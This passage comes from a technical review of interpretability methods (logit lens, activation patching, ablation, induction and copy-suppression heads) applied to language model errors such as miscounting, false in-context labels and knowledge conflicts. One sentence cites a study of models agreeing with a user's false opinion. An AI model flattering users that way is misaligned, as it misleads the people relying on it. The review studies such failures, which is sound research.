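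Testing on new words rules out memorisation, but a probe for the letter p learns to count p's during its own training, so it could succeed even if the stream recorded only the word's spelling. As with Ootani's probes, its accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model had computed the answer.

The main evidence for suppression comes from applying the logit lens to about 100 wrong answers. At each depth, the researchers subtracted the probability of the correct count from the probability of the count the model eventually gave. This gap widened near the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP layer added about 4 percentage points, the last attention layer 9 and the last MLP layer 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP layer accounted for almost all the widening, about 7.5 points.

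However, this probability gap can widen without any suppression. Suppose the wrong digit leads by 0.8 logits at every layer. The gap is about 0.4 percentage points when the two digits share 1% of the total probability and 38 points when they share all of it, although no layer has changed their logit difference. The gap must also end above zero in this sample because the researchers selected cases where the model answered wrongly. Plotting the logit difference at each layer would avoid the first problem and show whether the correct count ever led.

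The activation patching results give limited support to the competition account. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B reduced the correct count's advantage by 10 to 15% of the difference between the paired prompts. But Datta and colleagues kept only pairs in which the correct count already beat the average of its two main rivals on the prompt supplying the activations, so the result is weak evidence about errors. They also did not test whether removing the late components would let correct counts emerge. They describe the count as never reaching a form that affects the prediction, which fits the model failing to use the count at least as well as it fits rival answers outweighing it.

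Similar patterns appeared in the larger and instruction-trained models, but none had more than 9 billion parameters. The pattern also depends on the task. When Venkatesh gave models lists of repeated words, the wrong number overtook the correct one at 85 to 93% of the network's depth in the three models that failed. This did not happen in Qwen2.5-3B, which had shown the clearest late widening on letters.

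### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

The opposite sequence also occurs. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, studied 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that middle layers often favoured the wrong answer before later ones corrected it. The main test used 278 pairs of contexts that differed only in a word or phrase that reversed the right answer, such as a negation. For each pair, Deng measured how far one answer led the other in each context, then subtracted:

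difference(l) = lead in context A − lead in context B

If a layer favours "positive" by the same amount in both contexts, that default cancels out. Deng recorded the largest swing away from the final answer between 25% and 90% of the network's depth and, separately, the last depth at which the sign disagreed with the output. The models chose correctly on at least 97% of the pairs, so the swings could not be seen in their outputs.

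To check whether the logit lens had created the swings toward the wrong token, Deng copied activations from the middle layers into a neutral prompt. In the Qwen2.5 models, the copied activations pushed the output toward the wrong token. In Llama 3, the logit lens showed a swing of 0.72, but the copied activations produced one of only 0.023. A tuned lens trained on similar prompts shrank the swing, and one trained on general text restored it, as would be expected if the first tuned lens had learned to predict the final answer instead of reading out the intermediate one.

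For most pairs, the correction doesn't depend on the last layers, although Deng describes it as a late rescue. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the sign last disagreed with the output 55 to 59% of the way through the layers, on average. When Deng removed the contributions of the last 15% of layers from a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. The failures were concentrated where the theory predicts. Among the third of pairs with the deepest swings, 11% of answers flipped, compared with none among the third with the shallowest. On a second task, which tested who did what to whom, the figures were 29% and 3%.

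Training can also change the middle of the curve without changing the answers. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B only on its outputs raised its held-out accuracy to 100% but made the swing, measured by transplanting activations, 2.8 times as large. Adding a penalty for wrong answers that lead in the middle layers gave the same accuracy and cut the swing by 67%.

### Late changes without a separate pathway

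Whether a sample consists of errors or successes, movement in the late layers will tend to be toward the answers the model gave. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) compares errors and successes in models that process images and text. Abrupt late changes occurred at similar depths in both, but in different directions. When image and text conflicted, 85% of the errors moved toward the text, while 89% of the correct answers moved toward the image or held steady. Similarly, Agarwal and colleagues found that the sign a model wrote in its working increased its lead late, whether that sign was right or wrong.

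Some errors show no reversal. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compares cases in which a model accepted a user's false opinion with cases in which it disagreed. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference between the two groups was greatest at the final layer, with no earlier peak that a later step reversed. Belrose and colleagues found an earlier peak in three much smaller models that had read false examples, so the pattern may vary with scale, task or both.

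Even when a reversal occurs, the curve doesn't identify its source. In the invented example, the late MLP layer that raises "1" over "2" might be a rival to the counting mechanism, or it might be the layer that writes the correct digit for other words but received a faulty input for this one. Either would produce the same fall in the curve at layer 7.

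## Comparing inputs the model gets right with inputs it gets wrong

Researchers often compare an input the model gets wrong with a closely matched one it gets right, known together as a contrast pair. They swap activations between the two runs to see which components cause the outputs to differ. They do this to learn whether a late layer suppressed the right answer or passed on an earlier mistake.

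### Building a contrast pair

The second prompt determines which components the comparison can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Comparing this prompt with "The Louvre is in" reveals components that deal with the landmark. Comparing it with an Italian translation reveals components that deal with language, but may miss those that recall the fact, because both versions can use the same ones. The comparison can't detect a component that does the same thing in both runs, even if the answer depends on it.

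Activations belong to token positions, so the two prompts should have the same length, with corresponding words in the same places. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, handles unequal lengths by copying activations only over the positions both texts have, but this doesn't ensure that the words at those positions correspond. The two prompts also need the same candidate answers, since the usual measure is the logit difference between two fixed tokens. Their format should match too, unless the researcher is studying format.

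Even a comparison of well-matched inputs can reflect a habit of the model that is unrelated to the task, such as a general preference for common animal names. For questions such as "Which animal is bigger?", Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* adding versions that ask which is smaller, so that any such preference cancels out on average.

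One design is to ask the same question in two formats, such as Venkatesh's ten apples separated by commas or by spaces. The right answer is the same in both runs, and the model makes a real error in one of them, so the design is well suited to studying failures. A later section examines such a pair for comparing decimals. The design's weakness is that components that merely detect commas will also differ between the runs.

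Another design keeps the prompt's format and changes its content. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) changes only the starting year in prompts that the model should complete with a later year. Positions in the two prompts line up well, but the model often gets both right, as it does with the Colosseum and the Louvre. The comparison then shows how the content reaches the answer, but it provides evidence about errors only if the change makes the model fail.

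Researchers can also collect naturally occurring successes and failures. These failures are the ones that matter in practice, but the two groups of inputs usually also differ in length, topic and difficulty. The activity of a component that responds to difficult questions would then differ between the groups even if the component had no part in the errors.

### Copying activations in both directions

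Activation patching takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out. The researcher runs one prompt and saves its activations, runs the other prompt unchanged, then runs the other prompt again with one activation replaced by the saved one. Let D be the logit difference, correct minus rival. When the activation goes from the correct run into the failing run, the normalised effect is

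repair = (D_patched − D_failing) / (D_correct − D_failing)

A value of 0 means no change and 1 means full restoration. Copying in the other direction gives

damage = (D_correct − D_patched) / (D_correct − D_failing)

Suppose that "10" leads "14" by 2.0 when commas separate the apples and trails by 0.8 when spaces do. Copying one head's output from the comma run into the space run changes the lead from −0.8 to +0.6. The repair effect is 1.4/2.8 = 0.5, which corrects the answer because it exceeds the required 0.8/2.8 ≈ 0.29. Copying the same head's output the other way lowers the lead from 2.0 to 1.3. The damage effect is 0.7/2.8 = 0.25, and the answer stays correct because causing the error would take more than 2.0/2.8 ≈ 0.71.

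Heimersheim and Nanda stress that restoring components, which they call denoising, and corrupting them, which they call noising, can identify different components. If the right answer requires both A and B, restoring only one doesn't repair the answer, but corrupting either one damages it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one repairs the answer, but corrupting only one has no effect.

In the apple example, the head's effect is 1.4 logits in one direction and 0.7 in the other because it depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that this interaction is small when the two runs are similar and can grow as they differ more. They ranked attention heads by their effect in each direction. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural.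 The correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium when the prompts had entirely different names. Inputs that a model naturally gets right and inputs it gets wrong usually differ by far more than a name.

A successful repair also doesn't show where the error began. A late component's output in the correct run reflects what earlier components did in that run. At the extreme, copying the whole residual stream at the final position after the last layer always repairs the error completely. The earliest place where a small patch works is more informative.

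A patch that merely damages the model can also produce a positive repair effect. In the apple example, a patch that moved all the logits closer together would score up to 0.29. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's logit separately.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes interventions of this kind as the gold standard for locating the causes of a model's behaviour. Their main drawback is the amount of computation they require, because each component needs a separate run.

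### Patching a single path

Because a change to one head's output reaches every later component, ordinary patching can't show whether the head raises the wrong answer's score directly or alters the input to another component that then raises it. Path patching, which Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets the change reach only a chosen receiver.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain the method with a network that has two layers, f0 and f1:

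output = f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route to the output. Replacing only the innermost x with the other prompt tests whether the second layer uses the first layer's result. If the output doesn't change, that route doesn't matter for this pair of prompts. The same test can distinguish a component that competes with the counting mechanism at the output, by writing "14" directly to it, from one that corrupts the counting mechanism's input.

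The method can also show how much a plausible explanation leaves out. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a simple account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. In a two-layer model, the routes in that account explained 28% of the heads' effect on the model's predictions, and adding a few more raised this to 49%.

*APP* (2025) warns that automated searches may omit rival components, those that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probabilities instead of logit differences can also hide them.

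### Zero, average and borrowed activations

Without a matched prompt, a researcher can still ablate a component by setting its activation to zero, to its average over a dataset, or to its value on a randomly chosen prompt. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows that these replacements remove different amounts of a signal, and sometimes none of it.

They used pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single attribute. If a neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing a with the value v delivers a "dose" of

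λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the signal that separates true from false unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. Suppose the neuron has activation 3 on the true statement and 5 on the false one. Replacing the 3 with an average of 3.5 gives a dose of 0.5, which halves the signal. Replacing it with the 5 from the false statement gives a dose of −1. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 4, which makes the neuron's signal for "true" four times as strong, so a researcher who expected zero to silence the neuron would draw the wrong conclusion.

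Instead of using a matched prompt, researchers can also add random noise to the embeddings of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in a similar word, using factual questions on GPT-2 XL. Peak effects were two to five times as high with noise as with the swap, and a clear peak around layer 16 with noise largely disappeared with the swap. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that don't occur on ordinary text, and recommend the swap.

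### When other components compensate

The self-repair that McGrath and colleagues and Rushing and Nanda described complicates every test that removes a component. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report an example in GPT-2 small. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", three attention heads help to write "Mary". Removing all three lowers the lead of "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly triple their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. The three heads therefore appear to contribute almost nothing when tested by removal. Removing them together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

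A backup head can look unimportant while the main heads are working. Gong and colleagues therefore measured each head's effect before and after removing the main heads, and ranked heads by the increase. The ranking scored 0.94 at separating the known backups from other heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.67. The approach is less well established elsewhere. Across four kinds of mechanism, its rankings correlated only weakly with direct measurements of repair (0.12 on average).

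Ahmad and colleagues dispute the idea that such components are inactive until needed. They had four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for about half of the verdict. Of 81 later directions that these neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the neurons' signal, and 52 of those opposed it. Weakening the signal also weakened this opposition, which looks like compensation even though no inactive component has switched on.

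Several of these counterweights reduced the right verdict's lead on both true and false statements, which matters for the second premise of a competition account, rivalry. Direct attribution on a true statement would make such a component appear to support "false", when the component was damping whichever verdict the main neurons favoured. This evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, although seven of ten heads tested in GPT-2 small behaved the same way.

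The backup response may strengthen at the same time as copy suppression weakens. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one at a time, ten heads that retrieve information from the prompt in a 410-million-parameter model. The backup response grew, while copy suppression, in which heads lower the logit of a token already in the prompt, fell almost to zero. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backups did not trigger the backup response, so that response must depend on other routes.

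Later layers also correct earlier ones in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven families of open models, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote. How strongly it does so depends on how much the previous layer wrote. Removing a layer can therefore also remove the next layer's correction, so the net effect can be small even though the removed layer was active.

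### Invented buttons on live websites

These methods work best when a model gives one answer at a known token. An agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, rarely does this. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it used live websites. At each step, the agent received a description of the page and a list of available actions, with instructions to choose from the list. Over 300 episodes, 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, it tried to type into a search field that wasn't on the list.

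In the late layers, the logit lens showed words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore", which fit the agent's goal but not the page, so competition between mechanisms seems a natural explanation. Earlier research had traced some invented answers to MLP layers overshadowing attention heads, so Aghzal and colleagues strengthened heads and weakened MLP layers in dozens of combinations. The best combination tripled the output of every head in layer 22 and halved that of three MLP layers. It fixed 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. Disrupting single components in valid steps did cause errors, but these were often garbled strings rather than the plausible buttons and fields that the agent invented by itself, which makes them weaker evidence than errors of the same kind would be.

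The researchers then added noise to different parts of the prompt in cases where the agent had invented an element starting with "Search". Noise in the action list cut the probability of "Search" to 0.33, compared with about 0.67 for noise in the task description. Restoring the residual stream at layer 27 recovered 0.36, but this is the last of the model's 28 layers, so restoring the stream there nearly restores the output itself. Restoring any single attention or MLP layer recovered at most 0.075. The experiment shows that the action list matters, but not which mechanism uses it or what in the list causes the error.

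Even the importance of the list varied. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element, so it could recover the element's name from the record of its actions when noise obscured the list. Either source was enough in those steps, so corrupting only one could make that source look irrelevant.

To build contrast pairs, Aghzal and colleagues deleted the valid action that the agent had chosen and ran the step again. The agent invented an action in only 38% of cases. By the next step, the two runs chose the same action 28% of the time, and the pages they had reached shared about half of their words. Using only the first step avoids this divergence, but the deleted action is no longer valid, so copying activations from the original run into the new one would push the agent toward an element that now counts as invented.

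A linear probe predicted better. It read the last token of the prompt, before the agent had written anything, and separated invented from valid actions with a score of 0.80 on the same scale from chance to perfect. The agent may therefore settle on an invented action before it writes the name. Adding a vector derived from a similar probe, at the point where the agent begins to name an element, corrected 85% of invented actions and spoiled 7% of valid ones. When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format, the vector corrected only 58%. They had trained the probe on labelled examples of valid and invented actions, so even the 85% correction rate doesn't show that a mechanism for choosing a listed element was active but outweighed.

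## Copying from the prompt against the meaning of the task

Nobody has identified the mechanism that made the web agent invent its buttons, but researchers know in some detail how a transformer copies a token from its prompt. They have often blamed this copying mechanism for outweighing a better answer.

### The induction head

An induction head, which promotes whatever followed the current token earlier in the prompt, needs help from an earlier layer, because the embedding of a token carries no record of its neighbours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence A B C A B, after which the model should predict C:

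1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and writes that token's identity into the stream. Position 3 now holds "C, preceded by B".
2. In a later layer, the induction head at position 5 has B as its current token. It attends to the position marked "preceded by B", which is position 3, and raises the logit of the token there, C.

These two kinds of head are enough in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP layers, but larger models have a more complex version of the mechanism.

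The letters can stand for any tokens, so the method also works on sequences that never occurred in training. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it promotes "sat", then "on". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argues that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Experiments on newer models support this for simple patterns. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at learning artificial token sequences, while removing as many other heads had little effect. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), removing a few per cent of heads lowered accuracy by up to 18.3% on word-sequence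 tasks that the intact model solved almost perfectly.

Neither step depends on whether C was correct the first time. If a prompt labels one glowing review "negative", a head that matches reviews by their meaning will promote "negative" after the next glowing review.

### False demonstrations

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) studied this kind of error in eleven models of up to 20 billion parameters. Each prompt contained up to 40 labelled examples from a text classification task, such as sorting news stories by topic. In one version, all the labels were correct. In the other, the researchers moved every label to a different class, so that all business stories might be labelled "science".

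Averaged over 14 datasets, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J scored 65.5% with true examples and 37.4% with false ones. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the label implied by the false examples about twice as often after 40 examples as at the start, so its errors were not simply random.

Measured with the logit lens, accuracies with true and false examples were similar in the early layers and then diverged sharply. They diverged between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J, for all but two datasets, and between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B. Removing everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's accuracy with false examples to 47.7%. Removing only the attention heads from those layers did almost as well (47.6%), but removing only the MLP layers hardly helped (38.0%).

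To find the heads responsible, Halawi and colleagues scored each one by where it looked:

score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to all other labels) / (number of labels − 1)

Suppose the possible labels are "vegetable", "animal" and "sport", and the model has to classify "beet". A head that puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of other vegetables and 0.2 on the remaining labels scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. In the false version, those vegetables might all carry the label "sport". The five top-scoring heads in GPT-J raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's, compared with about zero for random heads. Setting their outputs to zero closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap on average and reduced accuracy only slightly with true examples. The heads were chosen on a toy dataset and tested on 14 others, so chance selection is an unlikely explanation.

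This is good evidence that specific heads promote the false label, but the evidence that the right answer was available is weaker. With the late layers removed, GPT-J still scored 16 points lower with false examples than with true ones, so more than half of the original 28-point gap had arisen by layer 16. In GPT-NeoX, the largest model, removing the late layers raised accuracy with false examples by less than one point.

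Whether the model made a mistake is also debatable, since someone who consistently relabels the classes may want the model to do the same. Halawi and colleagues addressed part of this objection by replacing "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B". The intermediate layers then did no better than chance, which suggests that with the original labels they had been using the words' meanings and not just learning which label went with which class.

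### The same failure in newer models

Newer models still follow bad examples, although the mechanism looks less like simple copying. Liu (2026, *In-Context Fixation*) gave six models with up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the label "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models preferred "dog" at most 12% of the time, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B fell from 86% to 0%, but recovered to 42% when one of the eight labels was "dog".

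In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens favoured "dog" in nearly every case around layers 9 to 11 and in none by layer 14. Liu concludes that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it. But Liu scored only descriptions of dogs, so a default preference for "dog" in the middle layers would produce the same result. With balanced labels, the rate also fell from nearly 100% to 49%, which is chance.

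The interventions leave the same doubt. In Pythia-1B, copying the attention outputs of three layers from a run on a prompt with correct labels into the failing run raised the probability of "dog" from 0.05 to 0.43, almost its normal level. But the correct labels included "dog", so the patch may have supplied the answer. Zeroing the heads that most favoured "cat" did not restore "dog", and it reduced accuracy with balanced labels. Liu therefore describes these heads as promoting labels in general.

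Copying a single token can't explain all of Liu's results either. When the examples had varied nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex", four models gave 42% to 67% of their probability to the set of nonsense words and less than 0.2% to "dog".

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, corrupted just one example in the prompt. Their models had to infer an arithmetic operation from up to eight worked examples, one of which might use multiplication while the rest used addition. In 81% of the cases where the corrupted example turned Qwen3-4B's right answer into a wrong one, the model had used the corrupted example's operation. It had to apply that operation to new numbers, so it wasn't copying a token.

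Probes detected both operations in the middle layers, and the logit lens showed both gaining probability near the end. This fits competition, but on average the incorrect operation did not overtake the correct one (0.22 versus 0.39 at the last layer shown). Removing five to ten of the heads most affected by the corruption improved accuracy by at most 11% in relative terms, and by only 1% to 2% in Qwen3-4B. Most of the errors must have another cause or one spread over many more heads.

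Greater scale does not reliably solve the problem. *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that larger Qwen3 models learn better from ordinary examples but are also more likely to choose the answer that misleading examples suggest. Tests of frontier models also gave no sign that scale alone enables a model to recognise when to disregard its examples. The study's internal evidence comes from Qwen3-4B, where, unlike in GPT-J, the components that favoured the misleading answer included late MLP neurons.

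### A head that opposes copying

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) analyses a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses copying, L10H7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero). After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war" instead.

An induction head matches earlier tokens against the current token, but L10H7 matches them against the token that the model is about to predict. McDougall and colleagues checked this from the head's weights and found that, for 95.72% of the vocabulary, a residual stream that predicted a token made the head attend to that token more than to any other. They also calculated the head's output when it attends to a token, and in 84.70% of cases that token was among the ten whose logits were lowered most. On ordinary web text, keeping only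 these two behaviours preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

L10H7 suppresses copying without computing the right answer. It lowers the logit of "love" but carries no information about "war", which becomes more likely only because other components already promote it. Direct logit attribution would still show the head contributing positively to "war" over "love". Such a head is evidence for rivalry, the second premise of a competition account, but not for presence, the first.

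How strongly L10H7 suppresses a word also depends on the heads that copy it. If a researcher removes those heads, L10H7 suppresses the word less, which partly makes up for the loss. This effect is called self-repair. Two suppression heads of this kind accounted for 39% of the self-repair that McDougall and colleagues measured on sentences about Mary and John like the one in the previous section.

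It is unclear why training produces such heads. They may correct a crude habit of repeating words or keep the model from becoming overconfident. L10H7 reduces overconfidence, while most other heads increase it. The Pythia models contain similar heads, but their effect is weaker.

### Repetition loops

Sometimes a model gets stuck repeating the same phrase. Induction heads may explain this, since each repetition gives them another match for the phrase and makes them more likely to continue it. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory called "induction head toxicity", in which these heads contribute so much to the logits that they outweigh the other heads, which would be a competition in the sense used here.

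The survey also describes a second kind of loop that doesn't need a repeated phrase in the prompt. It appears very early in training, and the model's attention collapses onto tokens with little content, such as line breaks. This loop seems to be a fallback rather than a case of copying outweighing a better continuation.

Evidence for the first explanation varies between models. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) compares the locations of induction heads with those of MLP neurons linked to repetition. The heads and neurons were concentrated in some of the same layers of Gemma-2B, but their locations did not align strongly in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B.

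Another explanation is that models repeat themselves because their training text is repetitive. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites supporting experiments in which ignoring repeated words during training changed how much GPT-2 repeated itself. The explanations are compatible, since the frequency of repeated word pairs in training also affects whether induction heads form.

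### Separate heads for tokens and concepts

Copying can involve more than one mechanism. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studies four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters and distinguishes heads that copy one token at a time from heads that copy the meaning of a whole word.

To find token heads, they took each head's output from a prompt with a repeated random sequence, copied it into a prompt without the repetition, and measured how much the probability of the next token rose. To find concept heads, they used words made of several tokens, such as "w-ax-wing", and measured the probability of the second token, "ax", before the model had written the first. A head that raises this probability is probably carrying the whole word. Token heads attended to the next token to copy, while concept heads attended to the end of the word, where models tend to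 gather its meaning.

In Llama-2-7B, removing concept heads made the model worse at translating and at producing synonyms and antonyms, but not at literal copying. Removing token heads ruined its ability to copy nonsense but left translation intact. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either removal, because either route can copy them. With 32 token heads removed, the model paraphrased text it would otherwise have copied exactly, and Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression.

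This is better evidence of distinct mechanisms than the earlier lists of heads. Halawi and colleagues identified heads that promote the false label but no matching group that computes the true one, and removing Liu's heads harmed right answers without fixing the wrong ones. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Bansal and colleagues in which copying ability declined almost linearly as they removed heads, starting with the weakest copiers. If nearly every head copies a little, a list of the top five doesn't isolate a mechanism.

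Even so, distinct mechanisms don't necessarily compete, and these two routes usually support the same word. If token copying had been holding back translation, removing the token heads should have improved it, but translation stayed about the same. The paraphrases are closer to evidence of competition because they reveal a different continuation that verbatim copying normally outweighs, although copying was the right response in that case.

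The separation between token heads and concept heads is also incomplete. One head in Llama-2-7B ranked third for token copying but also attended strongly to the ends of words. Some concept heads in OLMo-2-7B scored highly as token heads earlier in training. The results of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

### When following the prompt is right

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by 3 + 3. The intended answer is 7, although ordinary addition gives 6. After 16 examples, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters gave the intended answer 86% of the time.

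The circuit resembles an induction head but carries a rule instead of a token. Heads that attend to the previous token appear to detect that each example's answer is one more than the ordinary sum, and six later heads apply the same change to the new sum. When the researchers replaced the outputs of those six heads with outputs from a prompt containing ordinary sums, accuracy on the intended task fell to 0% because the model gave the ordinary sum every time.

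These heads carry out the task here, although by the reasoning applied to false demonstrations they would be the cause of the failure, since they make the model follow odd examples instead of correct arithmetic. The two answers are also not fully independent. If the heads add 1 to a sum computed in earlier layers, the model computes 6 first and then 7, and a layer-by-layer curve that moved from 6 to 7 would show two steps of one calculation.

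The same six heads can help or hurt the model within a single task. In base 8, which has no digits above 7, 25 + 16 is 43 rather than 41, but 60 + 16 is 76, as in base 10. The model got 93 of 100 sums right when the two bases give the same answer, and ablating the heads fixed the other 7. On 200 sums where the answers differ, it got only 30 right, and none with the heads ablated. Ye, Jia and Ren warn that zeroing the heads that copy false labels could similarly damage useful abilities, such as working out a cipher from examples.

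Strengthening the heads that oppose copying can also cause errors. When a prompt contradicts a known fact, L10H7 and a similar head, L11H10, favor the correct answer by lowering the logit of the false word. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, put the true word in the prompt instead and multiplied these heads' attention to it by ten. GPT-2 then gave the correct answer less than 70% of the time, because the heads suppress a word for being in the prompt, whether or not it is true.

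## Memorised facts against statements in the prompt

L10H7 suppresses words whether or not they are true, but in earlier experiments it looked like part of a mechanism for recalling facts. In those experiments, the prompt contradicted the model's parametric memory (the facts stored in its weights during training). This kind of conflict remains the best-known case for the competition account.

### World capitals

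Yu and colleagues paired each of 248 countries with the capitals of the others. In each of the resulting 62,992 prompts, they made a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked what the country's capital was. They counted a reply containing "London" as an in-context answer and one containing "Warsaw" as a memorised answer.

The training text of the Pythia models is public, so the researchers could count how often each name occurred in its 210 million documents. The more often a country appeared, the more often the models gave its real capital. They were more likely to answer with the city from the false statement if that city was rarely mentioned in the training text, such as Palikir, than if it was frequently mentioned, such as Beijing. Larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters tested, relied more on memory, and this shift appeared at smaller model sizes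 for the most frequently mentioned countries.

Yu and colleagues then used direct logit attribution on 200 prompts to look for heads that favoured one answer over the other. In Pythia-1.4B, they found a "memory head" in layer 15 that raised the logit of the memorised capital. Multiplying this head's output by a negative number increased in-context answers from 26% to 86% (the abstract gives 88%) and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%.

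This is weaker evidence for control than it seems, because a negative multiplier reverses a head's output instead of just weakening it. If the head had been adding 1.0 to the logit of "Warsaw", a multiplier of −0.7 would make it subtract 0.7. The result shows that the head can have a large effect on the answer, but not that its normal output was the reason the model didn't answer "London".

The intervention also increased the number of replies that began with "The capital of [country] is" from 7,961 to 57,440. Of those 57,440 replies, 92% gave the in-context city. A model that has started to repeat the prompt's sentence can finish it by copying, so part of the effect probably arose when the model began its reply, several tokens before the city.

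Pushing the model toward memory was harder, and amplifying the memory head raised memorised answers only from 43% to 50%. The interventions also didn't work on CounterFact, a dataset of facts from many domains, each with a false alternative. With the same heads and multipliers, both memorised answers and answers from the prompt became rarer, and invalid answers became more common. The words that the memory head promotes most strongly are largely geographical, so it seems to help recall places rather than facts in general.

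### The "Redefine" prompts

Ortu and colleagues took their facts from CounterFact. A typical prompt was "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and they compared the logits of "Google" and "Apple" as the next word. In GPT-2 small, the false word had the higher logit in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

At the last token, the logits of the true and false words both rose through the layers, and the false word began to pull ahead after the fifth layer. Attention heads contributed more to its lead than MLP layers did. Several heads in layers 7, 9 and 10 promoted the false word, while L10H7 and L11H10 supplied about 70% of the heads' total contribution against it. Removing those two heads reduced the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

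The two heads that favour the fact, L10H7 and L11H10, attended mainly to "Google" and lowered its logit. One would expect them to attend to "iPhone" and raise "Apple". They contributed −1.13 and −1.05 respectively to the false word's logit, the two lowest values in the network, but both contributed less to the true word's logit than the average for their layers. Ortu and colleagues suggest that lowering a word already in the prompt may be easier to learn than raising the right one.

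Lowering the logit of "Google" raises the probability of every other word by the same factor. Suppose "Google" has a logit of 15.0, "Microsoft" 13.8 and "Apple" 13.5. Subtracting 2.0 from the logit of "Google" makes the model answer "Microsoft". It would answer "Apple" only if "Apple" were already in second place.

Ortu and colleagues multiplied the two heads' attention from the last position to the false word by five. If all of L10H7's effect on "Google" comes through that one weight, its direct contribution goes from −1.13 to about −5.65. The intervention changed only two of the model's 33,264 attention weights, but it raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three weights raised the share from 30% to 50%.

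This is better evidence for control than reversing a head, because it amplifies something the heads already do. It is also some evidence for presence, since the same multiplier produced different true answers on different prompts.

### Where the true answers came from

Campregher and colleagues found that the subject's name contained the true answer in 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. Products such as the Honda Aviator and Microsoft Office 2007 carry their maker's name, so a model can answer correctly by copying "Honda" or "Microsoft" from the prompt.

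They multiplied the same two attention weights by ten, which worked slightly better than five in their tests, and looked at the two groups of prompts separately. GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time when the subject's name contained it and 23% of the time when it did not. In the second group, 45% of the answers were neither the true word nor the false one, as one would expect if the heads make "Google" less likely without supplying "Apple". These figures imply that about five in six of the true answers came from prompts that already contained them. GPT-2 could have recalled some of those facts anyway, so this doesn't prove that it copied them, but the evidence for recall from memory is much weaker than the overall rise to about 50% suggests.

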